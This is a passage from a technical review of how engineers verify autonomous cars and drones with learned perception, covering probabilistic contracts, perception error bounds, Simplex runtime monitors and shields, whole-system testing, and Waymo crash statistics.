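Multiplying the confidences assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful when the same simulation runs serve as evidence for several contracts, as ScenicProver allows. Adding up the chances that each bound is wrong avoids this assumption. The sum is 3 × 0.1 per cent, so the confidence is at least 99.7 per cent however the pieces of evidence are related. This is about three parts in a million lower than the product, 0.999³.

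The subtraction is a more serious problem for long chains. For a system with ten tested contracts to reach a probability of 0.99, each contract needs 0.999. At 99.9 per cent confidence, that takes about 6,900 runs without a failure, even if every run tests all ten contracts at once. Testing the whole system directly for 0.99 takes 688. Splitting a system into parts therefore strengthens the bound only if some of the contracts can be proved or safely assumed, because a contract with probability 1 subtracts nothing.

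### Spending tests only where the proof stops

Vin and colleagues get more out of their proofs with a new operator, the weak merge, which splits the conditions instead of the system. One perception contract covers clear air behind a wide vehicle. There the sensor makers' guarantees keep the median within 10 centimetres of the truth, so a proof settles the matter. A second contract covers all other conditions and needs tests. The weak merge of (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂) assumes that *A*₁ or *A*₂ holds and guarantees *G*₁ or *G*₂. Both guarantees here are the same 10 centimetres, so the merged contract gives that accuracy in all conditions. Its probability is a weighted average:

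*p*₁ × P(*A*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − P(*A*₁))

An older operator, the strong merge, would be useless here because it applies only when both assumptions hold, and these two never do.

In practice the tool does not need the value of P(*A*₁). It samples a situation and checks the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead, which are fixed from the start. If the proof applies, the tool records a pass without running a simulation, so it simulates only the remaining situations.

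In the braking study, the proof covered about 35 per cent of the situations. Eight hours of simulation produced 3,643 usable runs in the others, and in 197 of these the distance reading was off by more than 10 centimetres at some point. With the proved situations counted as passes, the perception contract held with probability at least 95.59 per cent. If the brakes meet their contract with the assumed probability of 99 per cent, the figure for the car is 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 per cent, at 99.8 per cent confidence. The controller does not lower this figure because its contract is proved. Without the sensor makers' guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave 92.55 per cent for perception and 91.55 per cent for the car. The weak merge gave a better result within 15 minutes.

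Vin and colleagues describe the lower figure as the result of testing the system as a monolith, which is not quite right, because their baseline also tests the perception contract and then adds the same assumption about the brakes. A true whole-car test would count as failures only the runs in which the gap fell to five metres or less, the limit in this study. A single 20-centimetre error in a reading violates the perception contract but probably harms nobody, so a whole-car test might well have given a higher figure than either.

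The printed counts also conflict. In the tested conditions, 5.4 per cent of runs failed. If perception never fails in the proved conditions, the failure rate over all conditions should be about 3.5 per cent. But the baseline, which simulated all conditions, recorded 220 failures in 3,594 runs, or 6.1 per cent, and that difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks the guarantee that the proof assumes, in which case 95.59 per cent is too high, or perhaps the two experiments drew different mixes of situations.

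The study's braking task is also easier than real emergency braking. The "camera" reading is the true distance plus a little random noise, so the car contains no neural network. The contract assumes that the car starts from rest and that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, whereas the US rule covers speeds up to about 28 metres per second.

The second study makes a cleaner comparison because its baseline does test the whole system. A simulated quadrotor drone flies along a wall in wind. It must never come within a metre of the wall or the ground, and must move closer whenever it is far from either. It estimates its position from satellite signals and a camera-based method that loses accuracy in strong wind. The proof covers the 53 per cent of situations in which satellite reception is good and winds are below stated limits.

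Neither method produced a failure in eight hours of testing. Whole-system testing completed 1,752 runs, which gives a lower bound on the probability of passing of 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61 per cent. The compositional method simulated 1,738 difficult situations and counted another 1,980 as passes by proof, so its bound was 0.001^(1/3718), or 99.81 per cent. Both bounds hold with 99.9 per cent confidence. After four hours the compositional bound was already 99.64 per cent, higher than the whole-system bound after eight.

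So the proof roughly halved the highest failure rate that the tests could not rule out, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. In general, if a proof covers a share *q* of the situations and no tests fail, this rate is multiplied by about 1 − *q*. Covering half the situations has the same effect as doubling the number of tests. Covering 99 per cent would have the same effect as running a hundred times as many tests, but only if the assumptions behind the proof are that reliable.

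Writing the proofs used to be the slow part. Vin and colleagues wrote those for the braking car by hand, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contract and Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the AI results in a rejected proof rather than a false guarantee. An engineer still has to make sure the contract is the right one.

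### A contract for a camera system

The radar comes with a guarantee from its maker, but someone has to devise one for the camera. Nobody can write down which images contain a vehicle, so researchers leave the images out of the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a perception contract, which assigns to each true state *x* of the system, such as a distance and a speed, a set *M*(*x*) of permitted outputs. The network's output must always lie in *M*(*x*) in the stated environments, and the controller must keep the system safe whichever of those outputs it receives.

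This division lets engineers test the claim about the network against labelled data and prove the claim about the controller, because that claim involves only readable code and physics.

Letting the set depend on the state avoids a single error bound that is far too loose in some states. Suppose the camera's error can reach 5 per cent of the distance, which is five metres at a distance of 100 metres and half a metre at ten. A single bound for all distances up to 100 metres would have to be five metres. The verifier would then have to allow for a car ten metres ahead appearing to be 15 metres away, and almost no controller is safe under that assumption.

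In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) build such sets from data and then adjust them to the safety requirement. They applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. For the aircraft, the method finds a set of states and environments in which the landing is safe, and it can also find conditions that may make it unsafe, such as a low sun. For the braking car, this would replace "works well in practice" with a list of testable conditions.

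Zheng and colleagues would put more into the contract than an error bound. Their assumptions include sensor quality and the maximum delay, and their expected properties include consistency over time and well-calibrated uncertainty. They add that such a specification is not a guarantee by itself; someone still has to show that the network meets it.

Conformal prediction is one way to get the numbers. An engineer collects *N* examples of the camera's error and sorts them by size. The bound is the error at position

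⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 examples and α = 0.01, the bound is the 990th smallest error. The method needs no knowledge of the network or the shape of the error distribution. It does need the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which the cases came would make no difference to their probabilities. Examples from summer do not meet that condition for a drive in winter.

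A drive also contains many readings, and a single bad one may cause a crash. The simplest way to account for this is to divide α among the steps. For 95 per cent confidence over 50 steps, each step needs 99.9 per cent, and with 999 examples the bound becomes the largest error in the data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids such conservative bounds by dividing the states into regions and computing a separate bound for each. A search algorithm chooses the regions to keep the bounds tight. A reachability tool then computes which states the system could reach at each step, using whichever bounds apply. On a simulated car that judges its position from images, and on a tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the sets of reachable states were much smaller than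 with bounds that vary only over time.

### Guiding an aircraft along a taxiway

An error bound gives only the range of possible errors, while a probabilistic abstraction also records how often each one occurs. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such an abstraction for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing.

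They sorted positions into five classes and angles into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and recorded how often each true class led to each estimate in a table called a confusion matrix. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified its angle correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5 per cent. The table then replaces the camera and the network. At each step, a random process draws an estimate according to the recorded frequencies, the controller steers accordingly, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next true state. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. The table's size does not depend on the network's, so this method avoids the limits on network size that constrain direct proofs.

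The process is unrealistic because it draws each step's error independently, whereas an aircraft taxiing at dusk gets many bad images in a row. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore split the images by brightness. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The researchers made a separate table for each group and computed the worst-case probability of the aircraft straying too far from the centre line over two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90 per cent probability of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

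| Light in the first and second period | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is wrong for every aircraft, ten times too high in good light and little more than half the true figure in the dark. From two contracts, one of which assumes bright light, an operator could learn that the system might be worth improving for daytime and should not run at night. Even 3 per cent in 40 steps is far too high for a certified aircraft, but the method at least shows where the problem is.

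Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer journeys. Suppose every period, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε if the aircraft's starting position meets some condition. Suppose also that the aircraft meets the same condition at the end of each period it completes safely. Then *k* periods in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. If ε is 1 per cent, ten periods have an error probability of at most 9.6 per cent. This is assume-guarantee reasoning over time, because each period's guarantee is the next one's assumption.

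These probabilities are calculated directly from the counts and have no confidence level. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals, but the calculation got no further than four steps in two hours. Peper and colleagues include the uncertainty in the abstraction by giving each entry a range of probabilities and taking the worst case. They also estimate the probability that a new environment falls within those ranges.

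Other researchers prefer to keep the images in the proof, and they have made quick progress. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train an image generator whose output varies only with a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. Their procedure decided every starting state on an emergency braking benchmark with an older generator, where the best existing verifier had left 38 per cent undecided. With the new generator, it decided over 80 per cent on a colour version that nobody had verified before. The range of lighting works much like the assumption in a contract, because an engineer can read it and compare it with the operational design domain. The guarantee still depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

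### Working backwards from the requirement

All these methods start from the network and determine what it can deliver. Engineers can also start from the system requirement and calculate what the network must deliver, using an operation from contract theory called the quotient. The quotient takes the contract for the whole system and the contracts for the parts that already exist, and gives the contract for the missing part.

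Incer and colleagues apply it to a car that must stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. At a distance *d* between 1 and 10, the system has to behave safely with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*). The controller achieves at least 1.58*r* − 0.622, where *r* is the share of pedestrians that the camera system detects, provided that *r* is at least 0.6. Setting the second expression equal to the first and solving for *r* gives

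*r* ≥ 1.02 − 0.063*d*

The camera system must therefore detect about 96 per cent of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 70 per cent at distance 5. The calculation replaces a vague demand for "good perception" with specific detection rates, which the team training the detector can check on a test set without knowing anything about the controller. The numbers are only illustrative, and the requirement is oddly lax at long range.

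*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to sequences of estimates. The method first checks that the controller is safe with perfect perception, which exposes any faults unrelated to the camera. It then computes the weakest assumption about the estimates that still guarantees safety, so the assumption rules out only errors that could lead to a violation. Proving that the network always meets this assumption would complete the argument, but that is rarely possible for a large network. Developers can instead use the assumption as a target for training and testing, or check the network's estimates against it while the system is running.

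## The view that the learned part should be limited while it runs

If a simple, verified mechanism can always keep a system safe, nobody has to verify the learned part. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the avionics maker Collins Aerospace argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it keeps that behavior from affecting safety. The size of the network then no longer matters, and engineers don't have to define "vehicle" in pixels. They have to verify only the mechanism, which can be ordinary code.

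### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. It has an advanced controller, which may be learned and has no guarantee, and a safe controller, which does less but has a proof. A monitor applies a switching rule to decide which of them is in charge. In each control cycle:

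1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where that command could take the system before the next check.
3. If the safe controller could still recover from there, the command goes to the machine.
4. If not, the safe controller takes over, and it keeps control until the monitor finds that the advanced controller can safely resume.

The safe controller does not need to match the advanced one. In a car that drives itself, it might do nothing but brake.

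### When the braking car has to switch

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle. Its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared, and they take 0.2 seconds to act. The car covers 4 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 37.3 metres to stop. If the distance reading can be 2 metres too long, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 39.3 metres. In general,

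trigger distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* the sensor error.

Each term is an assumption that needs support. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the trigger distance rises to 72.7 metres. The delay also has to include the time the computer takes to detect the obstacle. In *CarryOn* (2026), a study of robot assistants, perception took 171 milliseconds on average and the safety check took 21. Together they would take up nearly all of the 0.2 seconds before the brakes began to move.

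The engineer then has to prove, as an invariant, that the safe controller still succeeds from every state in which the switch can occur. A trigger of 39.3 metres is too short if the monitor checks the distance only ten times a second. At a reading of 39.4 metres the monitor does not switch, although the true gap may be 37.4 metres. By the next check the gap would then have shrunk to 35.4 metres, and the car could no longer stop in time. Adding the 2 metres travelled between checks raises the trigger to 41.3 metres. If the learned controller can also accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the trigger has to be 42.4 metres.

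With the right trigger, the proof is short. A state is safe if the gap is at least the stopping distance. Once the brakes act, every metre the car travels shortens its remaining stopping distance by a metre, so full braking from a safe state keeps the car in a safe state. The monitor passes the network's command only if the car will still be in a safe state at the next check. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, whatever the network does.

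### Finding the boundary for other machines

A formula is enough for a car braking in a straight line, but most machines need a computed boundary. One method is real-time reachability, in which the monitor computes at every cycle all the states the machine could reach and switches if any of them is dangerous. The method considers only the current situation, so it is less cautious than a boundary fixed in advance. But the computation has to finish on time, and in the car-following benchmark described earlier, even the fastest proof took slightly longer than the time between two commands. That proof covered a range of starting states, but a monitor would need to cover only one, with some allowance for sensor error.

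In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the heavy computation at the design stage. They compute the set of states from which each of several safe controllers can recover, and the robot assembles the relevant sets as it drives. On a wheeled robot following a path, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

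### Blocking single actions

A shield leaves the learned controller in charge and blocks or changes only its unsafe actions. At a reading of 42 metres, a shield on the braking car would block acceleration, which needs 42.4 metres, but let the car hold its speed for another tenth of a second, which needs 41.3 metres. A Simplex monitor that accounted for possible acceleration would already have braked the car.

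Software can generate a shield from a model of the system and a safety property. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that does this for simulated agents moving on a grid. The property is a formula for "the agent eventually reaches lava". The tool computes the risk of every action in every state and hides any action from the agent if its risk exceeds a threshold, such as 0.001. When no model exists, a program can learn an approximate one during training, as in Masaki Waga's method, which Hasuo and colleagues summarise. A shield built from a learned model greatly reduces accidents in training but cannot rule them out.

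### Monitors generated from formulas

Temporal logic expresses requirements about the order and timing of events. The braking rule might read

G (gap < trigger → F≤0.2 full braking)

where G means "at all times" and F≤0.2 means "at some point within the next 0.2 seconds". A generator turns the formula into a small program. Here the program needs one clock, which starts when the gap falls below the trigger and stops when full braking begins. If the clock passes 0.2 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm. An engineer can trace such a monitor back to its requirement, and can use the same technique to check a contract's assumptions after deployment.

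Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states, such as the grip of the road, or on future events, or because they take too long to evaluate. A monitor for "the car never hits anything" would raise its alarm only at the moment of impact, so engineers have to monitor an earlier condition instead. Tests can help them choose the threshold for that condition, but Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee.

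### The aviation standard

The aviation standard for this architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for drones and includes runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to design-stage verification. In the standard, the unverified part is the "complex function" and the safe controller is the "recovery function". An input manager checks the data before the monitor uses them.

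The standard separates the trigger threshold from the outer bounds of safe operation. A recovery function is in control between the two, and the mechanism has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer bounds. Designers must also work out the mechanism's coverage, the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. If the braking car's monitor works only in clear air and its brakes are guaranteed only on roads without ice, the coverage is limited to clear air and ice-free roads, and the car may use its learned part only when both conditions hold.

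The standard's main example is already in service on the US Air Force's F-16s. When a crash into the ground is imminent, a monitor takes control from the pilot and an autopilot flies a recovery manoeuvre. Here the complex function is the pilot, who can't be formally verified either.

### What the protection costs

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a system much like the braking car. A learned driver steered a simulated car, and a conventional laser-based detector could override it by braking. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. They ran each case ten times.

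| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With laser override | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With laser override and learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The override prevented every collision, but it stopped the car nine times out of ten for an obstacle that was not in its way. Giving the override the lane positions removed most of these stops. In a separate simulation, the safety layer reported the obstacle to the driving software and let it plan again, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes without an emergency stop. All these tests assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

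Protection can also improve performance when the learned controller is poor. *WAtcher* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that predicts the consequences of a robot arm's actions. In 60 arrangements with a hazard, such as a bottle in the arm's path, hazardous events fell from 43 to 6 with the monitor, and completed tasks rose from 18 to 44. In 60 arrangements without the hazard, the monitor raised three false alarms.

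However, the time taken by repeated interventions adds up. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) counted between 241 and 1,354 shield interventions per set of 200 simulated runs. In one set, the shielded system took 573 seconds in total and succeeded in 97 per cent of runs. Another method, which repairs the system's safety proof once for each new obstacle, took 96 seconds and succeeded in every run.

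### When the monitor needs perception

The stopping-distance proof assumes that the monitor receives the correct distance. If that distance comes from the learned camera system and the system misses a lorry, the monitor gets no sign of an obstacle and does nothing. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a circularity of this kind, in which engineers need trustworthy perception to show that perception is trustworthy.

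An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far a new image lies from the training data, often by comparing the network's internal signals with those recorded in training, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. But as Fenn and colleagues point out, many of these detectors are themselves learned, and a network can also fail on inputs that resemble its training data. False alarms are another problem. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand would brake the car every 100 seconds on average. Such a detector is useful as a warning, but it cannot provide the distance required for the proof.

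A better answer is to keep learned perception out of the monitor. Bansal and colleagues use a laser detector with a geometric guarantee that it finds any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* high, where *x* is the distance to the obstacle and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The range of this guarantee also limits the car's speed. If it ends at 30 metres for a certain obstacle, the trigger formula allows only about 17 metres per second. The braking car's monitor could similarly leave out the camera and use the shorter of the radar and laser readings. The median needs two accurate sensors, but the shorter reading overestimates the distance by no more than the permitted error if either sensor is accurate. The monitor would therefore be safe in rain or behind a motorcycle, though not behind a motorcycle in rain, and it would brake needlessly whenever one sensor read short.

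*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies the same principle to large models. A large model interprets images and instructions, but a network with only two layers of 32 neurons chooses the action. The small network's inputs are a short summary from the large model and either laser distances or the robot's position. A verifier looks for the regions where the small network is safe for every possible summary, including one based on a hallucination. A shield is needed only in the remaining regions.

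Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use learned lane detection, and they prove that this is harmless if lane detection works whenever obstacle detection fails. That condition seems doubtful because both outputs come from one learned system and the same sensor data, so a dark or dirty image could cause both to fail. If both fail, by their formulas, the car is at least as safe as one with no override but may be less safe than one whose override ignores lanes.

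Fenn and colleagues raise a further objection based on certification. Aviation grades functions from A, the most critical, to E. If the monitor and recovery function meet level A, current practice still requires at least level C for the learned function, and the monitor must detect all of its failures in all operating conditions. They doubt that this is feasible. Nagarajan and colleagues partly answer the objection by proposing to monitor the behaviour of the whole aircraft instead of the learned function. A monitor that checks only gap and speed does not need a list of the ways a network can fail. The level C requirement remains, however, so the learned part may still need some verification of its own.

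### When there is no safe state to fall back on

A car can usually stop, although stopping in a fast lane or on a level crossing creates a new danger. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the aviation standard allows several recovery functions, one of which can be a human pilot. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over populated areas. This protects people on the ground by sacrificing the drone, which would not be acceptable for a passenger aircraft. Where no recovery function exists, the coverage rule forbids using the learned part, which keeps the system safe but limits what it can do.

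Other road users can also make the fallback fail. If a stationary obstacle comes into view only 30 metres ahead, the braking car still hits it at about 9 metres per second, even if the monitor reacts perfectly. The invariant holds only if an assumption rules out such cases, for instance by limiting the car's speed where its view is blocked. Braking still more than halves the impact speed, which reduces harm but does not provide the guarantee that proponents of this view promise.

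### When switching itself is dangerous

If distance readings fluctuate around the braking threshold, a simple monitor could apply the brakes, release them and apply them again within a few tenths of a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out the machinery and makes the car unpredictable to a driver behind it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable.

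The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for handing control back than for taking it away. The car might brake at 42 metres but return control only when the gap exceeds the current trigger distance by ten metres. Designers can also set a minimum time between switches, so that the disturbance from one switch dies away before the next. Both rules keep the safe controller in charge for longer, so the engineer must prove that this controller is safe for that whole period. For a stationary obstacle, the simplest rule is to keep braking until the car has stopped.

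## The view that only tests of the whole system count

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system, whether engineers programmed its parts or trained them. They give the example of four driverless cars that reach a four-way stop at the same moment. Each obeys the right-of-way rule and waits for another, so none of them moves. Every car meets its own specification, and the fault appears only when all four run together.

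Sifakis and Harel's main reason is that traffic has no fixed set of parts. Cars and pedestrians come and go, and who affects whom depends on where they are. For systems with an arbitrary number of components, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds, even if each component is very simple. Standard development methods also assume that engineers know all the requirements at the start and can divide them among the components, which they consider unrealistic even for conventional systems of any complexity.

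*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) had already claimed that intensive research on automated compositional verification had not produced an automatic way to infer a whole system's properties from those of its parts with a reasonable amount of computation. The claim concerned conventional hardware and software, before learned components made the problem harder. It does not rule out arguments like the one for the braking car, where people chose the contracts by hand, and coding agents have since made the proofs easier to write. But that argument covers only one car following another in one lane, which is far simpler than a junction.

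### The case for hybrid designs

Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid design that uses neural networks for perception and conventional, model-based software for decisions. They reject training one large network and then testing it because they think the result offers too little explanation for critical use. They also think a design built entirely from conventional models cannot cope with the complexity of the road. The decision software handles tasks on three time scales: keeping a safe distance, carrying out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and completing the journey. Engineers can verify the collision-avoidance part separately with established control theory.

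They call this "relative verification" because it proves the conventional parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. Someone still has to define "correct" for a camera system, presumably as a probability. The result looks much like a contract, so Sifakis and Harel are closer to the modular view than their conclusion suggests, although they deny that proofs about the parts validate the whole system.

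### Statistical guarantees in two steps

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing work achieves no provable guarantee for systems with learned components. They say that formal verification handles only small networks or small changes to the input, and that testing finds faults without showing that none remain. The point about size is weaker now, since verifiers can settle some queries about a network with 138 million weights. But they are still right that a proof about a network cannot remove the uncertainty about which inputs it will receive on the road.

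They therefore define a network's failure rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs:

failure rate = Σ O(*x*) over all inputs *x* that the network gets wrong

Here O(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* in operation. The guarantee they want has the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated error and 1 − δ the confidence. They propose to reach it in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the complete system, usually in simulation, to see how its components interact and which failures matter. They then analyse the learned component in detail and carry its statistical guarantee back up to the system's requirement.

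Because failures of a network are easy to find, Bensalem and colleagues do not expect to get a useful guarantee for the network alone. They add a monitor that groups the network's internal signals from past decisions into boxes, some for good decisions and others for bad ones. A new decision passes if its signals fall in a good box. The data in each box bound the error rate there, and a separate test estimates how many future inputs will fall in any box. If 1,000 fresh test images fall in a good box and the network gets them all right, its error rate in that box is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

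Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining these two results to future work, so their approach is still a proposal. They also warn that a single error rate for the camera is enough only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. In fog, the braking car's camera and laser may fail together, and engineers would then need an error estimate for each input.

### How many miles without a death

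The most direct test of the whole system is to drive it. Suppose human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, and a driverless car is no safer. If deaths occur independently, the probability that the car covers *n* miles without one is at most

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

To show with confidence *C* that the car is safer, this probability must be no greater than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

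For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. A 2016 RAND Corporation calculation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes *n* about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

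By the same formula, road tests cannot show that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Sifakis and Harel doubt that autonomous systems can reach that level of confidence, and suggest scaling back the goal of full autonomy and dividing the work between people and machines.

### What driverless fleets have shown

A commercial fleet has now almost covered the distance that seemed impractical for a test programme in 2016. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, which are calculated from police records and official mileage. It counts crashes regardless of fault, leaves motorways out of the human figures, and weights those figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

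The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies have to report far smaller incidents than human drivers do, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22 per cent of 736 crashes passed this test. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The last row of the table shows the resulting rates, as given by Smart Cities Dive.

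| Type of crash | Driverless crashes | Driverless rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle (Waymo) | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

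The intervals are calculated from the crash counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its rates, and they treat the human rate as known. They therefore account for random variation in the crash counts but not for errors in the comparison. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes nationally go unreported, but that estimate may be wrong for these cities. The conclusion doesn't depend on this correction, because the reduction would still be about 74 per cent without it.

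Figures for individual cities are much less reliable. Waymo's injury rate varies little, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate it uses ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the difference between cities comes from the human data. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, whereas IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable ones. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the IIHS figure. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

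For a braking system, rear-end crashes matter most. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. Rear-end crashes still account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The IIHS results suggest that the Waymo car was in front in most of these.

Critics object that the human standard is too low because it includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis. But a regulator might reasonably hold a machine to a stricter standard, and the published comparison cannot show whether Waymo would meet it.

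The driving also covers a narrow range of scenarios. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo cannot yet match the human figures to its own by time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. A low average crash rate can also hide a fault that recurs in one rare situation, and CBT News reports several recent Waymo recalls alongside the favourable IIHS results.

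The evidence is weakest for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 271 million miles, and Waymo's table groups deaths with serious injuries. The large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but the RAND calculation applies only to a record with no deaths.

Fleet data arrive only after the cars are on the road, so they could not have justified the first driverless trip. Outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

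### How simulation reduces the burden

Sifakis and Harel describe a test system in which a generator chooses scenarios, a simulator runs them, and a monitor checks each run against the requirements and reports back to the generator. They reject the common argument that a low crash rate per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because a simulated mile on an empty road tests almost nothing.

Scenario sampling simulates only the situations in which a given type of crash can happen. Suppose a vehicle ahead brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, and one type of fatal crash can happen only then. Engineers can simulate 275,000 instances of hard braking instead of 275 million miles of driving. This works only if the frequency is correct and that type of crash cannot happen in the other miles.

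Importance sampling goes further by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of situation *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. Suppose the braking car follows a motorcycle in rain, where both the radar and the laser lose their guarantees, in one situation out of 10,000. Engineers simulate this in half of 10,000 runs, and the car fails in 50 of them. Each failure then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated failure rate is

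50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 1 in a million

Ordinary sampling would need a million runs, on average, to produce one such failure. But if motorcycles in rain are ten times as common as assumed, the true rate is ten times as high as estimated. Testing can also miss a type of failure that the test distribution rarely includes, however small the calculated error is.

Falsification searches for failures instead of estimating their probability. The monitor scores each run by how close the car came to breaking its requirement, for instance by the smallest gap, and the generator changes the speeds, weather or timing to push the car closer to failure. This often finds faults in far fewer runs than random testing, and engineers can use those faults to improve the system. However, they cannot infer a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because the generator chose each scenario based on the results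 of earlier ones.

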